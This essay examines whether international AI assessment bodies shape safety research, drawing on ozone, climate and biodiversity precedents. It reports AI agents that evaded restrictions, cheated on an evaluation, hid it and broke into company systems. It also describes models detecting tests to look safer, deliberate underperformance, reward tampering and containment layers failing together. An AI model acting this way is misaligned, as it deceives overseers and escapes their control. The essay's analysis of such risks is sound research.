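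Setting up a body also takes time. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, as a counterpart to the IPCC and IPBES. Governments negotiated for 39 months before founding it in Uruguay in June 2025. The UN Panel on AI took about 22 months to go from a promise in the Global Digital Compact to a published report. The chemicals panel has an explicit instruction to identify important research gaps, which the AI panel lacks.

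These calculations apply to findings, but research questions can last much longer. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC's fifth assessment gave the same range more than thirty years later. Climate scientists had learned a great deal by then, but the question was still worth studying. AI safety has questions of this kind, such as whether a method that keeps today's models honest will still work on much stronger ones. A list of such questions can stay useful after every test score in the same report is out of date.

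The research itself may then be the slower part of the process. A three-year grant lasts for five to nine doublings, so a doctoral student may finish a careful study of a model that nobody uses any more. Annual reporting does not help that student. Shorter grants might help, and experiments designed for others to repeat quickly on the next model might too.

### What happens when governments did not ask

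In the early 1990s the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) organised a Global Biodiversity Assessment to give the new Convention on Biological Diversity a scientific foundation. About 1,100 scientists and other experts helped to write and review it. But the convention's members had not requested the assessment, and they never formally accepted it after it was published in 1995. Even the summary for policymakers was 56 pages long.

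Cash and Clark (2001), in *From science to policy*, compare the biodiversity assessment with the 1985 ozone assessment. Ozone negotiators were looking for an authoritative account of the science when their assessment appeared, but biodiversity negotiators were deeply divided over whether they wanted one, and some refused to accept science from outside the negotiations. By this comparison, an assessment creates common ground only when enough governments already want to find it.

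The AI bodies have a better start than the biodiversity assessment did, because governments requested both the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. The United States has since turned against the Panel and withdrawn its backing from the report. A shared account of the evidence is of limited use for negotiating a treaty if the leading AI power does not accept it.

An assessment that fails to win over governments may still be useful for research. The National Research Council cites a reviewer who thought the biodiversity assessment had considerable hidden value in stimulating research, framing questions and bringing experts together. This is one person's judgement, and nobody seems to have measured the effect, but it suggests that scientists can benefit from a report without waiting for governments to accept it. Government acceptance matters a great deal for AI treaties but less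 for the research agenda, except where ministries fund the research.

### How the ozone panels worked

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for those who want assessment to have consequences. The 1987 treaty required countries to halve their production and use of CFCs, and set out how they could revise these controls. Under *Article 6* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), countries have had to review the controls at least every four years since 1990. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of experts, who must report within a year.

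The members can then act on the reports fairly quickly. They can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers by agreeing on an "adjustment", which binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an "amendment", which each country has to ratify. A timeline from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, sets the scientific assessments beside the revisions. The dates for ending use in the last column are for developed countries.

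| Scientific assessment | Next revision | Some of what changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 | An end to CFCs by 2000, instead of a cut by half |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | An end to CFCs by 1996; limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | An end to most uses of methyl bromide by 2010 |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 | Limits on producing some of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs |

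In *The Montreal Protocol*, Parson (1998) calls the treaty the first adaptive global environmental regime. It kept the same goal but revised the means as knowledge changed, because its founders accepted that they could not know at the outset what the goal would require. In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of his history of the treaty, Parson treats the expert panels as central to this arrangement.

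The sequence in the table does not prove that the panels caused the revisions, since the treaty was designed to put the panels' work before the revisions. The account of the technology panel in Parson's 2002 article is better evidence. The panel's organisers grouped the industry engineers by use of the chemicals, such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, with protection from antitrust law. The panel repeatedly told governments that they could cut further and faster than people had believed. These judgements were usually right or slightly too cautious.

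Firms released their best engineers to the panel because the treaty already required them to halve their use of CFCs, and governments were talking about going further. No firm could solve all its problems alone, so joining the panel was a way to get help. The engineers found substitutes, governments tightened the limits because substitutes existed, and the tighter limits gave more firms a reason to join. The panel so changed the technology it was assessing. The National Research Council lists as one of the panel's strengths that it dealt with companies' decisions about research, development and investment.

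This is probably the clearest case of an assessment that influenced what people worked on, though the work was more industrial engineering than academic science. But it is weak evidence that assessments have influence by themselves. According to Parson, when firms thought they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously and the reports were technically weak. Firms would still have looked for substitutes if there had been limits but no panel, though more slowly and often duplicating each other's work. Most would have had little reason to look without the limits, even with a panel.

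A treaty is not enough to make an assessment influential either. The panel on the environmental effects of ozone loss had the same legal standing and timetable as the other two, yet the National Research Council found no evidence that the substance of its reports ever mattered in policy debates. Governments had already decided that ozone loss was harmful, so further detail about the harm did not change what they had to decide.

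The 1985 assessment, however, came before the protocol, and the National Research Council considers it essential to ending ten years of deadlock. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, doubts that science determined the policy. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, and American producers complained that this gave their European rivals an advantage, so they had a commercial reason to support international limits. Five firms in four countries dominated production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. Grundmann calls ozone a "tame" problem, meaning one with a clear solution, and climate change a "wicked" one, which people can manage but not permanently solve.

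These accounts differ less than they seem to, because the National Research Council also mentions American industry's support and changes in international politics. An authoritative report can end a deadlock when the main parties are nearly ready to move, in which case both the report and their readiness are causes. Grundmann's argument shows that we should not expect the same report to have the same effect on a harder problem.

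AI resembles both the ozone and climate problems. A handful of firms in a few countries make the leading products, as with CFCs. But like fossil fuels, these products have spread through the whole economy, and nobody is offering a cheap substitute. AI also lacks a measure of success. The ozone panels could combine the chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere into one number and project it under each possible rule, so governments could compare the results. The closest equivalent for AI is the length of tasks that an agent can complete, but this measures ability, which does not necessarily make a system dangerous.

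No treaty on AI has a review clause like Article 6. The closest equivalent to the pressure on CFC users may be European law. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define those methods. Companies that have to meet an undefined standard have some reason to send their engineers to a group that is defining it. But Parson warned that firms withhold information when a panel's judgement could decide whether a particular company succeeds or fails, and frontier developers compete fiercely. Such a group would probably do better working on methods of containing or testing agents than on anything that ranked the companies' models.

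### Rival designs

Several researchers have proposed other arrangements, often because they doubted one of the five premises. The Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 is the most like the IPCC. It would be an intergovernmental body in which experts from many countries, working at some remove from politicians, sought a common position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Ho's group, which included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, acknowledged that broad political representation might prevent agreement in such a young field, and that the pace of AI might call for smaller and less official panels.

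The UN Panel has since answered part of this worry, because its members took a few months to agree on a report. It is unclear whether they could have agreed on anything more precise.

The same 2023 paper describes a more direct way to change research, an AI Safety Project that would give leading scientists computing power and access to advanced models. Its influence would not depend on others reading a list of research gaps. Ho and colleagues warned that companies might refuse access to their models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from companies, where they could do more good. Training new researchers would weaken the second objection, but that takes years.

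Pouget and colleagues preferred two assessments to one. In *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, Pouget explains that the UN would run a slower process to build agreement among governments on broad policy questions. Another organisation would report more often on the extreme risks of powerful systems, and its work would feed into the UN's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that, under the Carnegie plan, the UN's report should cover benefits as well as risks, to interest as many countries as possible, and should involve policymakers, as the IPCC does.

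Bommasani's general concern about plans like this is that several groups can usefully gather evidence at the same time, but if several seek consensus, they may produce more than one. The history of ozone assessments offers some support. Before 1985, American, British and other bodies published separate assessments, and none had enough standing to support an international agreement until the efforts merged. Defenders of the Carnegie plan can answer that the ozone bodies all did the same job, while the plan's two bodies would do different ones. But that holds only if the two bodies keep to their jobs. The UN Panel turned out to be fast, and for its first brief it chose loss of control, the other body's natural subject.

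Bommasani argues that the International AI Safety Report is the best available collection of evidence but that nobody has a process for turning evidence into agreement. He would give that task to researchers, through the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS could begin with a year-round working group, a one-year track for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting results, and public debates with polls of researchers before and after. He suggests starting with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and which measures should decide whether a law applies to a model.

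Bommasani answers the possible objection that politics is no business of a scientific conference by noting that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and has widened its scope many times. The conference's dependence on industry money is a more serious problem. He compares it to conflicts of interest in reviewing papers, which NeurIPS manages with rules, but an organiser can replace a reviewer much more easily than a major sponsor.

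This design has an advantage over every official body in shaping the research agenda, because many AI researchers already choose projects with NeurIPS in mind. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in 2024. A new track would reward researchers for reviewing and comparing existing studies, which the field now values less than new results. But governments have not asked NeurIPS for advice and may disregard it, as they largely did with the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN Panel existed, and the polls might now be most useful as a supplement to the Panel's work. They could show how much AI researchers disagree on a point that the Panel's 40 members have agreed on.

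The experts Jackson and colleagues convened saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would compare many independently built risk models and explain the results to governments. But they thought the IPCC's search for consensus had exposed it to influence from governments that preferred low estimates. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar preferences. A body with many participants would have more legitimacy but find it harder to agree, while a small one might not get the information it needed.

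Part of this objection applies only to the IPCC's procedure, because governments do not approve the text of the UN Panel's reports or the International AI Safety Report. Commercial pressure is harder to avoid. The workshop's participants suggested an independent body to collect incident reports, like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and airlines can use without going directly to the regulator. This would give assessors evidence they now get only when a company chooses to publish it.

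They also pointed out that models can give different estimates of a risk and still support the same response. For example, one model might put the annual damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $1 billion and another at $50 billion, but in both models faster software repair would prevent more of the damage than better detection of intruders. A research funder could therefore start with software repair without knowing which total was right, although a finance minister would want to know.

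## What the AI bodies have put on the research agenda

The three main publications identify surprisingly different research needs. Only the Singapore Consensus was written to list research worth doing, and faster software repair is already among its priorities. The UN Panel lists subjects on which it thinks the evidence is too weak. The International AI Safety Report points out gaps subject by subject and leaves readers to choose among them.

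### Three areas of research become four

The 2025 Singapore Consensus divided technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control. It followed the principle of defence in depth, in which each layer of protection can catch what the others miss. If tests miss a fault, good design may prevent the harm, and if the design fails too, someone monitoring the system may still intervene.

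In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth area.

| Area | Question for researchers | Example from the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How likely is a harm, and how severe? | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Development | How can developers build a system that does what they intend, and verify that it does? | Filtering dangerous material out of training data |
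| Control | How can people monitor a running system and step in? | Checking the AI systems that supervise other AI systems |
| Societal resilience | How can society withstand failures and misuse? | Repairing flaws in critical software faster |

The first three areas are about AI systems and the companies that build them, while resilience mostly concerns everyone else, such as hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. A hospital can prepare for AI-assisted attacks without knowing which model the attackers will use. The document says the growing number of incidents shows that prevention is not enough. It describes resilience as "elevated" to a separate area, so the subject was not new in 2026.

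### Why misuse, open models and oversight moved up

Bengio and colleagues single out three groups of problems that became more pressing in the year between the two meetings.

The first topic the AI bodies have put on the agenda is misuse, especially cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and help with biological weapons. They report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. This helps defenders only if they can repair flaws as fast as they are found. Suppose the maintainers of a program can repair 20 flaws a month and used to learn of 10. If a 1,000 percent increase means they now learn of 110, their backlog grows by 90 a month. Better tools for finding flaws would make the backlog longer, so research on repairing flaws is worth more.

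For biological weapons, the main difficulty is measuring how much a model would help an attacker. On some tests, models already outscore experts with doctorates, but test scores don't show what an attacker could do in a laboratory. An *uplift study* gives better evidence. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model on the same harmless task, which resembles a step in making a weapon. If 5 percent succeed without the model and 15 percent with it, the model has tripled the success rate, though most people still fail. Bengio and colleagues want more such studies and agreed thresholds for how much help is too much.

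Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the second concern. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is much better at hacking than its predecessors. If the estimate holds, a comparable open-weight model will be available between July 2026 and April 2027. Researchers who start work on a safeguard only when a closed model becomes dangerous would therefore have at most a year to finish it.

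The priorities here include filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it, which the writers consider currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Another is "tamper-resistant unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge so that retraining cannot easily restore it. Developers would also retrain their own models for harm before releasing them, to see how bad the result could be. None of these methods is reliable yet, which is another reason for the new emphasis on resilience.

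The third concern is that AI systems are getting better at undermining human oversight. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which can make test results meaningless. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10 percent of real tasks but recognises 80 percent of tests and follows the rules in all of those. Testers will see it break the rules in 2 percent of tests. If the next version recognises 95 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, that rate will fall to 0.5 percent, and testers may conclude that the new version is four times safer.

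Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, even in safety tests, so a fault in the supervising system can hide a fault in the one it supervises. The list therefore includes developing tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI supervisors.

The 2026 text does not rank its seven policy areas, but it comes close to naming favourites when it lists five directions that recur in all of them:

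- agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk
- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
- safety practices within organisations
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets

Bengio and colleagues also admit that a lack of research is not always the problem. They believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They call the science on child sexual abuse images "comparatively mature" and name standards and adoption as the main obstacles. A funder who wants to reduce that harm soon would do better to help companies adopt existing tools than to pay for new ones.

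### The UN Panel's seven gaps

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave seven examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

1. whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to growth in the whole economy
2. how AI will change employment, particularly for people at the start of their careers
3. how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse biology and chemistry, and when this could lead to a deliberate pandemic
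4. how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, and how much pollution and waste it produces
5. what effects the AI supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of old hardware
6. whether laws, standards and company policies on AI work in practice
7. how AI's effects on individuals add up to changes in culture, civic life and social cohesion

At least four of these problems concern AI's aggregate effects. Researchers have measured how much faster a programmer works with AI and how a chatbot affects one user's mood, but not what happens when a billion people use such systems for years. Measuring that requires national statistics and long-running surveys more than laboratory experiments. Economists and social scientists would need years to do this work, and AI companies have little reason to fund it.

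| Subject | Singapore Consensus, 2026 policy areas | UN Panel's list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Yes, by non-state groups |
| Effects on users and society | Mental health and child safety | How individual effects add up |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No |
| Jobs and economic growth | No | Yes |
| Environment and supply chain | No | Yes |
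| Whether governance works | No, since policy research is out of scope | Yes |

The only clear overlap between the two lists is biological and chemical misuse. They conflict little because they are mostly meant for different researchers, but a government with one budget for AI research would have to choose between them, and neither list would help it choose.

The UN list oddly omits loss of control, even though the Panel's executive summary warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Another chapter explains that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal the risks that arise when several interact. The members may have limited the list to gaps in evidence and seen control as a gap in methods. A funder who read only the list would not have learned that the Panel was worried about control.

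The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI planned thematic briefs on the environment, child safety, and AI governance instruments and how to judge whether they work. It also mentioned briefs on sectors including space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The environment and governance match gaps on its list. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

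### What the International AI Safety Report stopped covering

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, covered a wide range of harms. The second edition, limited to "emerging risks", dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the concentration of the AI market and the gap between countries in AI research. It still covered cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control and effects on jobs.

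The UN Panel has taken up some of the dropped subjects. It lists the environment as a gap and plans a brief on it, and several of its main findings concern market concentration and inequality between countries. Privacy and copyright are not among its listed gaps or planned briefs. Lawyers and regulators were already working on both, so researchers are unlikely to forget them, but no international panel on AI now regularly reports what is unknown about them.

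"Emerging" describes how new a risk is, not how serious it is. Biased hiring software was still harmful in 2026, but a funder could easily mistake a subject's absence from the second edition for a judgement that it no longer matters.

Changes in AI also affected what the writers emphasised. When asked at a February 2026 panel what had changed between the two editions, Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and deal with one another with less human oversight, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

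### How an outline and a phrase spread

The clearest documented influence of these bodies is on each other. Bengio and colleagues say that the 2025 International AI Safety Report inspired the structure of the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus's chapter on risk assessment refers readers to the matching chapter of the Report, and its chapter on control is subtitled "Monitoring and Intervention", also the title of a section in the Report.

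Resilience has a less straightforward history. The Report's second edition, published in February 2026, contained a section on building societal resilience five months before the Singapore Consensus gave the subject its own area. But resilience already had a smaller place in the 2025 Singapore text, so each document may have influenced the other. Some of the same people wrote both, and the two documents may simply reflect the same change in their views.

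The term "evidence dilemma" also spread from the two full editions of the Report to the summary that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in July 2026, but its meaning changed slightly. In the Report, a government that acts early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, while one that waits may act too late. The Panel's summary mentions only the danger of waiting. The difference matters for research because the original version calls for studies that would detect risks sooner and studies that would test whether proposed safeguards work. Someone who knew only the Panel's version might fund the first and neglect the second, although the Panel does list the effectiveness of governance among the gaps it identifies.

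The IPCC's chapter outlines seem to have influenced researchers outside the IPCC too. For AI, the outline and the phrase so far show only that people who write one assessment read the others and often help write them.

### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing evaded their restrictions, cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The panel says its members relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and earlier research. They did not investigate the break-in themselves.

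The brief's most important distinction is between a system that fails because it lacks ability and one that is *misaligned*, meaning that it competently pursues the wrong goal. Better training can correct a lack of ability, but making a misaligned system more capable can make matters worse, because it gets better at reaching a goal nobody wanted it to have. Passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* present the incident as an example of misalignment.

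According to *IA fuera de control* (2026), an article in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, the members say that how far such a failure can go depends on the agent's goals, capabilities and environment. The environment includes the agent's tools, data and permissions, and the controls placed on it. Stricter controls can limit what an agent does without changing its goals.

This suggests two lines of research. The first would study how training produces unwanted goals. The brief discusses *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and *reward tampering*, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. The second would study how to contain an agent with a bad goal so that it cannot do much damage.

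Containment is harder than it looks because safeguards can fail together. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, and each fails in 1 attempt out of 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once in only 1 attempt out of 1,000. But suppose that in 5 percent of attempts the agent finds one way past all of them, such as an administrator's password. The combined failure rate is then

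0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 51 in 1,000. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same password opens would hardly help. The brief reports that several layers did fail at once in the incident, including network isolation, the handling of credentials and monitoring. Researchers who want to improve containment should therefore look for such shared weaknesses first.

The members also describe disagreement among experts about the worst outcomes. El Cronista reports that some consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, with less severe possibilities in between, such as lasting economic disruption. The brief also reviews practices from other industries, including designing systems on the assumption that parts will fail and combining human authority with automatic shutdowns.

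The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said it was releasing the brief as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. This timing helps explain why the first version was unedited. It also gave the press release more influence than usual, since few journalists had time to study the brief. The press release states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and both Common Dreams and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* attributed the phrase to the Panel or its report without mentioning the press release.

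### How governments reacted

On the day the brief appeared, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories called for mandatory tests before companies deploy new models, enough access for independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

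This call was probably not a response to the brief. It mentions neither the brief nor the Panel, and 22 signatories could hardly have agreed on a text within hours. The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the Panel was probably responding to the same events.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and the brief in the same statement. He encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI companies and safety institutes, to engage with the Panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). If those experts share unpublished test results, the invitation may add more to the Panel's evidence than any of the speeches.

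Two days later, Bengio told a high-level meeting of the Security Council that countries needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also asked for rapid and accurate incident reporting. Since the Panel makes no recommendations, Bengio was presumably speaking for himself. A common definition would help researchers, who cannot tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent if every company counts them differently.

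American leaders had been more dismissive. In the week before the brief, President Donald Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. During the General Assembly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not free AI companies from liability, Hindustan Times reports. Neither was discussing the brief, so their remarks show attitudes in Washington but not the government's view of the Panel's evidence.

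### Grants, joint tests and company plans

Money or laboratory time that somebody moved because of an assessment would be better evidence of influence than speeches. The most obvious place to look is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. It began with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

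The fund opened six months after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report and two months after the first Singapore Consensus, so both could have influenced it. But the institute had published its own alignment research agenda in May 2025, the same month as the Singapore text, so that agenda cannot have taken much from the finished version. The institute also houses the Report's secretariat, and Bengio is on the fund's advisory board. Even if the fund's call for proposals quoted the Report extensively, it would be hard to tell whether the Report had influenced the fund or the reverse.

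A decision by a funder with no such ties would be more convincing. If a science ministry in Kenya or Brazil, for example, started a programme on one of the gaps the UN Panel identified and said the report had persuaded it, the Panel could reasonably take some credit.

The British government announced funding for research on resilience two years before the Singapore Consensus made it a separate area. The £8.5 million, announced in May 2024, was for research on "systemic" AI safety, which aims to protect society and its infrastructure from AI's failures and misuse.

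Joint tests by government institutes show a similar pattern. The international network presented its first joint test of an AI model in November 2024, before the Report's first full edition. In 2025 its members tested models in ten languages, a year before the UN Panel warned that AI performs much worse in most languages than in English. A joint test of AI agents came only two months after the first Singapore Consensus, which is very little time to plan one. Singapore helped lead that test and had hosted the conference that produced the Consensus, so both may reflect what its officials already cared about.

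Companies had their own plans before any of these bodies reported. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for testing whether their models had become dangerous, including in biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite these frameworks as a reason risk assessment matters. If a company's next research plan resembles the Singapore Consensus, the company may have followed the Consensus, or its staff may have helped write their existing plans into it.

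On 12 September 2026, nine days before the UN brief came out, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for slower progress in AI capabilities and for independent evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea of evaluators, according to El Cronista.

Citations are easier to collect than any of this, but they are less informative. A policy brief from United Nations University lists the Report's 2025 edition among its additional resources on AI deception, which shows only that its writers knew of the Report. Automatic counts can also be wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the 2026 edition twice in its references, once as a website and once as a preprint, so a program that doesn't check for duplicates would count it twice. Many references will probably be as generic as those that Vasileiadou and colleagues found for the IPCC.

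### Why nobody can have measured the effect yet

No study can yet have measured how the UN Panel changed research, because the Panel's first report came out in July 2026. Jin and colleagues followed research topics for ten years after a prize, whereas the oldest full edition of the International AI Safety Report is less than two years old and the first Singapore Consensus is newer.

If a funder takes six months to write a call and another six to choose projects, and the researchers need a year to get results, the first funded papers will appear two years after a list is published. On that rough timetable, papers responding to the 2025 Singapore Consensus would appear in May 2027, and papers responding to the UN Panel's gaps in July 2028. AI researchers who need no new grant can work much faster, so some effects could show earlier. But a lack of visible results in 2026 would be poor evidence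 that the lists had no effect on research.

### Did events move research first?

The rival explanation is that incidents, new capabilities and companies' own priorities changed the research, and the international bodies recorded what was already happening. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives this explanation considerable support, because Bengio and colleagues link many of their priorities to recent events.

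| What had happened | What the writers asked for |
|---|---|
| Attackers used AI for largely automated cyberattacks, and models became much better at hacking | Harder tests, tools that favour defenders, faster repairs |
| Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse | Uplift studies and safer open-weight models |
| Sexual deepfakes spread as open video models improved | Filters for training data and safeguards that survive retraining |
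| Chatbots supported vulnerable people in harmful beliefs and plans, and some users died by suicide | Broad searches for unknown risks before a model's release |

Researchers had also started on some of the problems independently. The UN Panel cites work from 2025 by Needham and colleagues on models that recognise tests, and by van der Weij and colleagues on models that deliberately do badly in them. Both predate the 2026 list, in which such behaviour is one of the main concerns. In 2025 the European Commission published a draft template for reporting serious AI incidents, a year before shared reporting became a theme in New York.

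The rival explanation is probably right about where most of these subjects came from, but it is less convincing about what happened next, because an event rarely determines how scientists should respond to it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a funder could reasonably have paid for better network security, research on how training produces unwanted goals, or a study of why a company neglected basic precautions. The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described current training methods as a graver concern than neglected security. If research on training now grows faster than research on containment, the brief may have contributed, but so may METR's investigation and the companies' own worries.

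The Panel's influence should be easiest to detect on subjects that neither events nor companies are pushing. The AI supply chain is a good candidate. It is on the UN Panel's list but not among the Singapore Consensus's policy areas, and AI companies have little to gain from a close study of mines and discarded hardware. Suppose that over three years the number of papers on it grows by 60 percent, while similar subjects that the Panel left off its list grow by 20 percent. On the measure that Jin and colleagues used, the gap is

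log(1.6) − log(1.2) ≈ 0.29

which means about a third more papers than the comparison would predict. A trade dispute over minerals could produce the same result, so researchers would have to check for one. For cyberattacks the same comparison would be almost useless, because so many other people already have reasons to study them.
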